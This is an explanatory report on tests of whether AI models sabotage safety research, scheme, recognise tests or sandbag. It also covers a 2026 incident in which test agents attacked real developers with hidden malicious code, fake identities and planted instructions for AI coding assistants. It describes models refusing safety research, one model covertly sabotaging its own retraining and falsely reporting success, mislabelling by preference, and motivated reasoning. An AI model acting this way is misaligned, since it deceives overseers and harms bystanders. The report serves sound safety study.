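6. **Human review.** People read flagged transcripts and decide whether the model really sabotaged the work.

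AISI told the auditor to get the tested model to "sneakily sabotage the task, without the user noticing". This instruction sometimes spoiled the harmless scenarios AISI used for comparison. In one, the auditor turned a task about improving mathematics into one about teaching models to do pupils' homework, which models sometimes refused, so AISI also ran a version without the instruction.

### The first study

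*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed sabotage. A grading model flagged a small share of transcripts, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm, usually because the tested model had a reasonable justification for doing the work imperfectly.

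Humans reviewed only some of the flagged transcripts, so sabotage subtle enough to fool the grading model could have gone unnoticed. AISI had little to tune the grader on because it had no real cases of sabotage. It could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5, so the result for GPT-5 is weaker evidence.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research, whereas GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. The first two models sometimes objected to the aim of the research, for example on the grounds that a model should be able to report wrongdoing. Other reasons they gave were that they should not take part in their own training, or that a change was too far-reaching to make without human approval. Refusals depended most on the purpose of the research. The overall refusal rate was the same whether or not the research would change the tested model.

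Models also refused requests during real work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some text for the study because the research involved deception. On another project, a researcher wrote a list of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered, which got Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, to help.

Refusing openly is almost the opposite of scheming, and a company might welcome some of these refusals. But they weaken the test, because a model that won't start a task never gets the chance to sabotage it.

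### The April 2026 update

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four newer Claude models with an improved version of the evaluation. The new version had 297 scenarios, according to UK AISI's summary, and the models worked alone on each task. None of them sabotaged the research unprompted. Mythos Preview and the early version of Opus 4.7 almost never refused, which removed most of the earlier problem with refusals. But all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. That could be ordinary failure, though deliberate underperformance could look much the same.

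AISI added a second test, in which the sabotage had already begun. A separate model produced realistic records of an agent sabotaging safety research. AISI cut these records off at various points and gave them to the tested model as its own earlier work. The tested model could report the sabotage, correct it or continue it.

| Model | Sabotage when unprompted | Continued sabotage already under way |
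|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (early version) | None found | 0% |

The unprompted test gives more direct evidence of whether a model would start sabotage in a real company, but when every model scores zero, it can't show which one is more worrying. Models do score differently on the continuation test, which also covers a situation that could really occur, since one agent may take over a task from another. UK AISI thinks models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in situations the test doesn't cover, but this is unproven.

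Small differences between these rates are weak evidence that the models differ. By a standard calculation, AISI would need about 460 independent cases per model to reliably tell a rate of 7% from one of 3%, and more than 5,000 to tell 4% from 3%. The order of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 could easily be due to chance.

Mythos Preview also hid what it was doing more often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview's output to the user contradicted its private reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for the other two models. AISI doesn't know what caused the difference. The models rarely recognised that someone else had written the earlier work, so Mythos Preview was probably not just deferring to its author.

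The zero for Opus 4.7, apparently the best result, may partly reflect the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Kirk and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 was notably more likely to mention that it might be in a test.

Neither study shows how other developers' newest models behave. AISI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, a different kind of misconduct from sabotaging research.

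### What changes a model's behaviour

A test can show that a model misbehaved without showing why. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to find the cause by changing the situation and measuring whether the behaviour changed. They tested 23 models in 11 scenarios, with 628,653 samples in total. In one scenario, an AI assistant sorts a chief executive's messages and can bury one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, an AI spam filter can hide a security alert about AI.

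The researchers varied 12 features of these scenarios independently. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model pursuing an aim. These included whether its goals conflicted with people's, whether it faced replacement, whether anyone would review its actions, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and an instruction not to do things people would disapprove of.

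They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the chance of misbehaviour:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

P is the chance that a model misbehaves, b is the starting level for that model and scenario, and each c is the contribution of one feature. The results are changes in odds. For example, multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a 10% chance to about 14% and a 50% chance to 60%.

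To compare the two groups of features, the researchers measured how much better the regression fitted the data with the strategic features alone (A), the others alone (B) and all 12 together (C). The strategic features' share of the improvement is (A − B + C) / 2C. If A were 60, B 50 and C 100, that share would be 55%.

The real share was slightly over half, and most models fell between 30% and 70%. The figure depends on which features were chosen, so the individual effects are more informative. Giving a model a goal, or putting its goals in conflict with people's, multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5. Where these two features had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Telling models not to act against people's wishes also made a large difference.

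Overall, the strategic features did not have a larger effect on more capable models. These models did seem more sensitive to conflicting goals, but that may have an innocent explanation. The effect was especially large for the newest Claude models in a scenario where a user asked them to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When goals conflicted, the models often asked for clarification instead of sending the email. That broke the instruction, but a cautious human assistant might have done the same.

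UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* concludes that the misbehaviour in earlier tests was partly a sign of genuine misalignment. The paper itself says it offers no direct evidence on that question. This more cautious reading seems better, because the study measured what models did and had no explicit account of what they believed or wanted.

### Anthropic's search for failures

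AISI's first two sabotage studies found no unprompted sabotage, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found some. It followed up earlier work in which models blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. The team, which included Anthropic staff and an AISI researcher, wrote simulated workplaces, ran models in them using Petri and looked for serious failures.

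In the clearest case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional project to train away some of a model's ability to report on itself. After Gemini objected, the project lead overruled it and restricted its posting. Gemini then found that the training program would load any suitable file from a certain folder without checking it. It put a file of zeros there, so the training ran for three hours and removed nothing. Gemini reported success. It disclosed what it had done only when the lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved file.

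Gemini interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Because there were only 20 runs, the true covert rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and ten other models never did in 200 runs. Many of them overrode their instructions openly, including Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven.

These results don't contradict AISI's, because neither of AISI's two sabotage studies tested a Gemini model. The search focused on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, so the scenario may have suited them unusually well. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank models. Anthropic may have an interest in making a rival's model look bad, but the same work reports serious failures by Anthropic's own models.

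In one of these, Claude models had to label transcripts in which another Claude model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help run mass surveillance. The question was only whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers changed what they said would happen to the labels:

| What the prompt said about the labels | Wrong labels, Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Opus 4.8 |
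|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" labels will train future models not to refuse | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| "Compliant" labels will be used as the bad examples instead | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must have changed the labels. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7% in the first condition, largely because the model often declined to give a label. When the researchers instead added an official option to decline, several Claude models still gave wrong labels, in up to 26.7% of cases. Four models from other developers made far fewer mistakes with the original prompt, but the researchers had picked issues that Claude models have preferences about.

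This is a problem for AISI's method, which relies on an AI model to flag sabotage for people to review. A grading model with the same objections as the tested model might not flag its sabotage. Testers can check for this by planting known sabotage in some transcripts and having people read a random sample of the transcripts the grader didn't flag.

Other failures in the study fit the definition of scheming less well. GPT-5.5 obeyed a dishonest user, a fictional founder who asked it to delete the record of a suspicious $35,000 payment. In another scenario, Opus 4.5 concluded that its company was misreporting a safety result. After the company's systems blocked its email to outside auditors, the model gave evidence to a nervous employee and helped her word a question to outside researchers. It pursued its own aim against its instructions, but many people would sympathise with that aim.

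### Apollo Research and OpenAI on covert behaviour

Apollo Research and OpenAI measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task, so that they didn't have to identify a model's aims. They built 26 evaluations covering more than 180 situations. One type gave a model an impossible programming task, which it could falsely claim to have finished. OpenAI then trained two of its models to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting.

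The training reduced covert actions about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But on a separate test made from conversations typical of real use, it only reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. The tests used different methods, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable, but the second is a good reason to doubt that the training would work as well outside the laboratory.

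OpenAI suspects that the models partly learned to recognise tests. The researchers checked this by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about being in a test and decreased when they added them. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied how o3 reasoned about who might be checking or scoring its work. In a post for OpenAI's research blog, they describe a scenario in which the model was under pressure to falsify a log. Late in one stage of training, before safety training, it misbehaved in 95.2% of samples and wrote about graders or oversight in 54.9%. By the time OpenAI released o3, those shares had fallen to 0.7% and 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good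 reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders and oversight.

In a different scenario, where o3 learned that a high score on a test would stop its release, the share of samples with misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8% over the same period. Testers who used only the log test would have missed the increase.

Apollo Research also tests models for developers before release. It found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 deceived people strategically more than any frontier model it had studied by May 2025. In July 2026 it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. How reassuring that is depends on how safe those models were. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Testers need to be free to decline, because otherwise a weak test can be taken as evidence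 that a model is safe.

### Contrived scenarios

Many of these situations are contrived. The fictional workplace in Gemini's test combined an ethical objection, a dismissive boss, disabled safety checks and an easily exploited program. Järviniemi and colleagues argue more generally that if testers can push a model into almost any behaviour by designing the right situation, its resistance to shutdown in a test may show only that it is easy to manipulate.

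Testers can partly address the objection that their scenarios are contrived by changing one feature at a time. If a model interferes more when it faces replacement, across many pairs of otherwise identical scenarios, the wording of one strange scenario can't explain the difference. Real events can also look contrived. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its code. A company that runs thousands of agents will eventually put one in an odd situation.

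But a contrived scenario can't show how often a failure will happen in normal use. Gemini's sabotage rate of 11 out of 20 applies only to that scenario.

### Models playing a part

A model may behave badly because the scenario reads like a story about a rogue AI. Language models learn from text that includes fiction, and they tend to continue a text in the same manner. This could explain some of the continuation results in particular, because the tested model receives a story in which the sabotage has already started.

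Järviniemi and colleagues found some support for this view. Models misbehaved about as often whether or not misbehaviour would achieve anything, although this should matter a great deal to a model pursuing a particular outcome. They suggest that models may respond more to whatever stands out in the story. But their stories usually described goal conflicts at length and only hinted at whether misbehaviour would work, so the models may have missed the hints.

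The labelling experiment suggests the opposite. The task was dull and offered little story to act out, yet changing the consequences greatly changed the answers of several Claude models. Gemini's sabotage is harder to interpret. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It sabotaged covertly in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight. The difference is too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

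Role-play would still be dangerous in a real workplace, because a model playing a villain could delete real files. The cause of the behaviour matters more for choosing a remedy. If the story causes it, clearer instructions and a less dramatic setting might prevent it, but they may do little if the model has a stable aim of its own.

### Words that assume intent

Critics also complain that words such as "scheming" imply an intention that the tests haven't established. An article by Summerfield and colleagues on what is needed to show that a model schemes makes a similar criticism and influenced later work at AISI. Järviniemi and colleagues write of "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" behaviour because their observations often have other plausible explanations.

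More neutral terms help, but even "covert action" requires a judgement that the model withheld something deliberately. Testers usually base this judgement on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the action. Governments still have to judge whether an omission was deliberate, because accidental omissions need a different remedy from deliberate ones.

The better way to tell a mistake from concealment is to test what each explanation predicts. A model that fails to mention changes by mistake should be just as likely to leave out ones its user would welcome, while a model that is hiding changes should mostly leave out those the user would reject. A tester can measure this difference without deciding whether the model has intentions in the human sense.

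### A schemer that waits

The hardest objection to answer is that a careful scheming model would behave well until it had a better chance. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their test could miss a model that would sabotage research only when it was highly confident of not being caught.

Testers can make misbehavior more tempting by telling the model that nobody will review its work, but a model that schemes well might not believe them. AISI wants to search harder for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic. Reading the model's reasoning could reveal that it is waiting for a better chance to misbehave, if it still reasons in text people can understand. None of these methods would reliably catch a model that was good enough at hiding its scheming.

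A scheming model would also find it difficult to behave well in tests while waiting for a real opportunity. Companies run many copies of a model at once, and each copy would have to tell real opportunities from tests without consulting the others. One careless copy could expose the rest. A model that waited too long might also lose its chance when the company replaced it. The possibility of waiting is therefore a weaker objection to testing today's models than to testing a future one that could recognise tests reliably, and a clean result is still evidence that a model isn't scheming carelessly. But a developer shouldn't give a powerful model more freedom just because it behaved well in these tests, and should still limit what the model can change and have someone else check its most important work.

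## Incidents during testing and the tests built from them

In July 2026, AISI's agents attacked real people during a test that was supposed to stay inside a simulated network. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### What the agents did

The agents had to break into a simulated company network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI gave them open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which filter out dangerous requests. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* adds that a mistake in the instructions for some runs led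 the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules.

In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to get into the simulated network by the expected methods and searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise. Coincidences, including a project name that matched a keyword from the exercise, led it to two software developers who had nothing to do with AISI. The agent reasoned that if it could insert malicious code into one developer's software, an automatic update would carry it into the simulated network. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours trying.

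The agent offered the project a genuine bug fix with the malicious code hidden inside. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the code and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied it, swapped the code for a new version, and used a second account to pose as a satisfied user who had checked the change. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Demir began to doubt his conclusion, but he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change.

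The agent also sent the developers messages and files under false names and left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant they might use. In another run, a Mythos 5 agent published its login details so that other agents working on the same challenge could use them, and some later did.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, both in a single run. It opened accounts with outside internet services and put an attack server online, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The attack could not have worked because of the server's settings.

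Mythos 5 was responsible for the other 17 actions, but most of them came from one agent's long campaign, so comparing its 17 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 2 exaggerates the difference between the models. Counting runs is fairer, and Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). Even these rates are rough, because finding another agent's accounts made unauthorised action easier.

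### How AISI found out

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

The response was quick, but the alarm came late, since the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The agent was noticed because it disguised its traffic, so one using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

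AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and helped it remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted. AISI published its account on 4 August and said it would work with METR on an independent review. It also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of older tests for similar behaviour.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance. It accepted some of the blame, saying it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. A warning had come on 21 July, four days before the unauthorised activity began, when AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

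### Other models that reached real systems

Several companies had similar incidents in 2026. The table uses Anthropic's own assessment for its cases and Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* for the others.

| Developer and model | What the model did | How it got online |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, several models | Entered Hugging Face's systems and reached some internal datasets and login credentials | Got round controls meant to block internet access |
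| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used a leaked login to enter a security company's database | Misconfigured test environment |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Misconfigured test environment |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | Misconfigured test environment |
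| Anthropic, early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Misconfigured test environment |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a flaw in a real website and changed its database | Outside tester's error |

The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* also lists Google and Moonshot AI among the companies that have disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by agents. That description could include incidents that never involved a real system.

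The Hugging Face attack was by far the largest incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

In every case in the table, the models were supposed to be offline, so better isolation might have prevented the companies' incidents. AISI's agents had permission to use the internet and did not try to break out of their test environment. That environment worked as intended, but its design was flawed.

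Companies may also have missed some incidents. Anthropic found its first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search left out a set of tests that also had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A government that asks a company about such incidents should also ask which transcripts the company searched.

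### Turning the incident into a test

An incident shows that a behaviour is possible, but measuring how often it happens or comparing models requires repeated runs under controlled conditions. On 28 September, AISI published an evaluation that gave agents the opportunity to carry out an unrequested supply-chain attack against targets outside the scope of their task. This time everything was simulated, including the open-source projects. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

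The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Plushcap's summary of an article by the security company Socket, agents in the simulations also used deceptive identities, bypassed safeguards and acted without sufficient permission.

Both percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. If each model had that many independent runs, the gap would probably not be due to chance, but GPT-6 Astra's true rate in these scenarios could be anywhere from about 18% to 43%.

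The percentages count completed attacks, so they depend on ability as well as willingness. GPT-5.6 Sol is the weaker hacker, and it may have tried more attacks than it completed. To find out whether GPT-6 Astra is more willing to attack, testers would need to compare how often each model tried.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's safety overview, which says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. They could both be right, since a model could break fewer rules across a wide range of tasks and still complete more attacks in the situations AISI chose. But a lower average across many tasks is little comfort if the rarer violations are more serious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

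Anthropic built simulations from the incidents too. In one, a hacking exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A model that attacks a target because it has correctly identified the target as fake may be harmless in practice. But Mythos 5 also said its surroundings were simulated when it attacked real systems, so testers can't take such statements as proof that a model would have behaved better outside the simulation.

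### Why Mythos 5 kept going

AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* on 23 October, the same day that Anthropic published a separate analysis. Both organisations restarted Mythos 5 from points in the July attack and changed the information it had.

AISI gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, like the ones agent software writes during long runs. AISI then either let the model continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. In some versions, AISI edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

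The Indian Express reports that the edit did not reduce the rate of attacks. Mythos 5 often agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried it out. In its reasoning, it justified the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never made the opposite mistake of concluding that a simulated target was real. Ordinary confusion should produce mistakes in both directions, so AISI called this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model carry on with its task.

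Anthropic's analysis suggests that the timing of a warning matters. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives the results:

| Point in the attack | Change to what the model saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before it began | None | Started the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before it began | Its notes warned of harm to real people | Started the attack in 13% |
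| Under way | None | Stopped of its own accord in 2% |
| Under way | Explicit evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

Anthropic called this "momentum". Once the model had taken several steps, its own progress notes led it to treat the plan as sound, and it continued despite later signs of harm. Momentum may explain why Anthropic's early warning had an effect and AISI's edits did not, because AISI's summary described an attack the model had already been working towards. The two organisations also worded their warnings differently, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

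The replays began at a point chosen because an attack followed it, so the 83% figure does not mean that Mythos 5 would attack someone in 83% of new tests. Kumari reports that three other Anthropic models started the attack between 0% and 13% of the time from the same point. This is good evidence that they would handle that situation better than Mythos 5, but they might make different mistakes in a run they carried out from the start.

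Anthropic had found similar bias in its earlier cases. In July, it described those cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on a model's stated beliefs. In the software package incident, the agent had explained away evidence that the system was real. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands from that incident, without the earlier history, they were much more likely than the original agent to recognise a real system.

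Neither investigation found the cause. AISI said that a model's written reasoning isn't enough to establish what drove its actions, and that doing so would take more information about its training. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single source for the bias, though more training on good conduct seemed to reduce it. AISI studied only cybersecurity tests, so it's unclear whether the same bias appears in other work, such as doing a company's accounts. GPT-6 Astra showed similar inconsistencies, which suggests the problem isn't limited to one developer.

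### Scheming, loss of control or excessive pursuit of a task

The July agent lied repeatedly, invented people and tried to hide what it had done, but this may not count as scheming. Most research definitions require a goal that people did not intend. Infobae reports that Anthropic concluded the model pursued no goals of its own, and AISI wrote that the agent acted to complete the task it had been set. It is also unclear whether the agent met the definition in S. 2938, which concerns deceiving a system's designers or operators, because the people it lied to were strangers.

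The incident was a loss of control under the bill's broad definition, because the agent operated beyond its intended scope. At least the false accounts and messages also fit the narrower definition that Ying and colleagues used, because they changed things outside the agent before anyone stopped it. The incident was far from the permanent loss of control that the International AI Safety Report describes, since AISI shut everything down within an hour of noticing.

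The incident seems best described as an agent pursuing its assigned task too far. The agent kept returning to the same challenge, and it used the false identities only to get its code accepted. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, because a reckless model sounds easier to fix than one with secret aims. But AISI reached much the same view and had less reason to favour it. It is unclear how far the model understood what it was doing, since it wrote in its reasoning that GitHub was probably real, yet treated the developers as part of the exercise.

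If a model had a hidden goal, clearer instructions would do little good. Its developer would have to find and remove that goal and, in the meantime, limit what the model could access. A model that pursues its assigned task too hard should respond better to clear limits, tasks it can solve within the rules, and training that rewards it for stopping. Opus 4.7 seems to be this second kind of model, because it went ahead with its attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

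The Mythos 5 case shows that clear limits aren't always enough. The model's goal may have been harmless, but once the attack was under way, telling it the truth barely changed what it did. For a model like this, someone has to set the limits before the run starts, and software has to be able to stop the run without the model's cooperation.

The bias also affects the choice of monitor. Anthropic found that a new monitor that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the software package incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Its live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour. A monitor should therefore have its own information about which systems are in scope instead of relying on the model's account.

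### Making the tests safer

In response, AISI said in its August report that it was building fine-grained controls on what agents in its cyber ranges could reach, and monitoring that could flag or block actions during a run. Staff would have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. They would also check that agents could solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

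Later that month, it said it would run hacking exercises of this kind without internet access until it had developed tighter controls, according to Infobae.

Meta now requires independent verification that a test environment is isolated, and has said its scenarios will not refer to real companies. Anthropic has set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These precautions are sensible for governments too. If a fictional company in a test has a name or web address that belongs to someone else, it could lead an agent to a real victim, as happened with Opus 4.7.

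Isolating an agent from the internet makes a test less realistic. A real attacker can look up documentation and download tools, so an isolated agent may score lower than it would if a criminal were using it. The unrealistic environment may also change how a model behaves, because a model that notices it is cut off from the world has good reason to suspect a test.

For tests of ability, AISI can put copies of common tools and documentation inside the test network to recover most of what it loses without a live connection. The agent would still be unable to use a website the testers didn't expect, and testers should say so when they report the score. That limitation seems minor compared with protecting people who never agreed to take part. If a test needs a live connection, testers can allow a short list of sites, preferably ones where the agent can't post anything, and have staff watch the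 run.

Tests of what a model does unasked are harder to contain without spoiling them. The most convincing test of whether an agent would deceive a stranger would use a real stranger, which no government should do deliberately. Testers can use simulated people and projects instead, but this could teach models to mistake the real world for a replica, and that mistake becomes more reasonable as the simulations become more realistic. Anthropic's research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided that it was looking at a complete replica.

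Testers can reduce this problem by telling agents to treat every person and system outside the stated scope as real. An agent that attacks one anyway has broken an explicit rule, even if it guessed that the target was fake. This would remove the excuse that Mythos 5 used, though it wouldn't show exactly how the agent would behave with a real person.

Containment also needs testing. In March 2026, AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of the software that isolates them. In April, AISI described putting an agent inside one of its own isolated environments. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can't escape may therefore still learn a lot about its testers, who should check what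 it can find before giving it a dangerous task.

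## Checking whether a result can be trusted

A well-contained test can still produce a wrong result. The model may behave better than usual because it has detected that it is being tested, hide an ability, or succeed by cheating. The test may also be broken, too small, or too unlike real use to support the conclusion people draw from it.

### Evaluation awareness

If a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do in real use. This problem matters most for tests of what a model does without being asked. It usually matters less when a tester openly asks a model to break into a simulated network, even if the model guesses that the network is fake.

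Souly and colleagues, whose study found no confirmed cases of sabotage, measured evaluation awareness in several ways. They had a language model search the transcripts for remarks about being tested, and people reviewed what it flagged. They also questioned models directly. In one version, a model saw a transcript from a test next to one from real work and had to say which was the test. In another, it saw a single finished session and had to say whether that session was a test. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, so direct questions can reveal awareness that a search for remarks would miss.

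AISI compared its own staff's real sessions with Claude Code to the same kinds of task run through its simulated AI company. The three Claude models it questioned could barely tell the two apart. The best, the early version of Opus 4.5, picked out the simulation 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and the other two did worse than guessing.

The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests. Models often explained that these situations were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the ordinary coding sessions. AISI had made the workplace realistic, but models could still tell from the task that it was a test. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet use models for many such tasks. They add that it does little harm if the same tasks come up in real use, since the model would be just as suspicious there. That seems right,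 but nobody can check it until companies give models those tasks.

In the same study, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but its zero rate means very little because AISI could not read its full reasoning. The rates also depend on how testers count. AISI's auditor can rewind a conversation when the tested model becomes suspicious, so counting only the final version of each conversation tends to give a lower rate than averaging over all versions.

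Apollo Research and OpenAI found in September 2025 that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. This is better evidence of a trend than rates from separate studies, which use different scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was much higher in the scenario where it sabotaged its own retraining (12 of 20 runs), but that scenario was much stranger.

Testers should publish how often the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested, next to the main result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a low rate doesn't prove that the model noticed nothing. Testers can also compare runs in which the model voiced suspicion with the rest, though those runs may differ in other ways. A more convincing method is to change the suspicion itself, as Apollo Research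 and OpenAI did by editing models' written reasoning. Testers who can't edit the reasoning can remove an obvious clue, such as an implausible company name, and rerun the test. If the behaviour changes, the first result depended on the clue.

### Sandbagging

A model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly, looks much like one that is bad at the task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of telling them apart. Researchers from AISI and two other organisations split into a red team, which prepared five models, and a blue team, which tried to identify which were sandbagging.

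Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless their input contained a secret trigger. The trigger raised their scores, so the red team could prove that they still had the ability. Cedar did badly on many kinds of task by imitating a smaller model's answers. Oak did badly only on hacking exercises, and its trigger was a change in how the list of tools was indented. The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to mislead the investigators. One overused double negatives, and the other switched between languages while reasoning.

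The blue team first spent 160 person-hours examining the models without being allowed to train them. It classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar, a sandbagger, was the only one fit for release. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it identified Cedar as a sandbagger and cleared one harmless model, but it became less suspicious of Oak, which it had been right to suspect. It ended with two of the five correct, which is no better than random guessing.

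The table shows how well each method did. The researchers tried the three methods marked "afterwards" only after they knew the answers, so those results are weaker evidence.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts for suspicious mistakes | Missed Cedar and raised false alarms about harmless models |
| Trying different prompts to raise the score | Unreliable, because harmless models improved too |
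| Having the model write the user's side of the conversation | Sandbaggers gave themselves away no more often than harmless models |
| Probes for deception in the model's internal numbers | Pointed to Cedar, but the odd habits set them off too |
| Probes for sandbagging in particular (afterwards) | About as useful as the deception probes |
| Adding random noise to the weights (afterwards) | Sometimes raised scores, but also when the model wasn't sandbagging |
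| Sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into features people can interpret (afterwards) | Found some suspicious features, but might also have raised false alarms |
| Training on one correct example of the tested task | Restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but some harmless models improved too |
| Training on an example of a different task | Worked on Cedar and failed on Oak |
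| Training the model not to refuse harmful requests | Did not improve either sandbagger |

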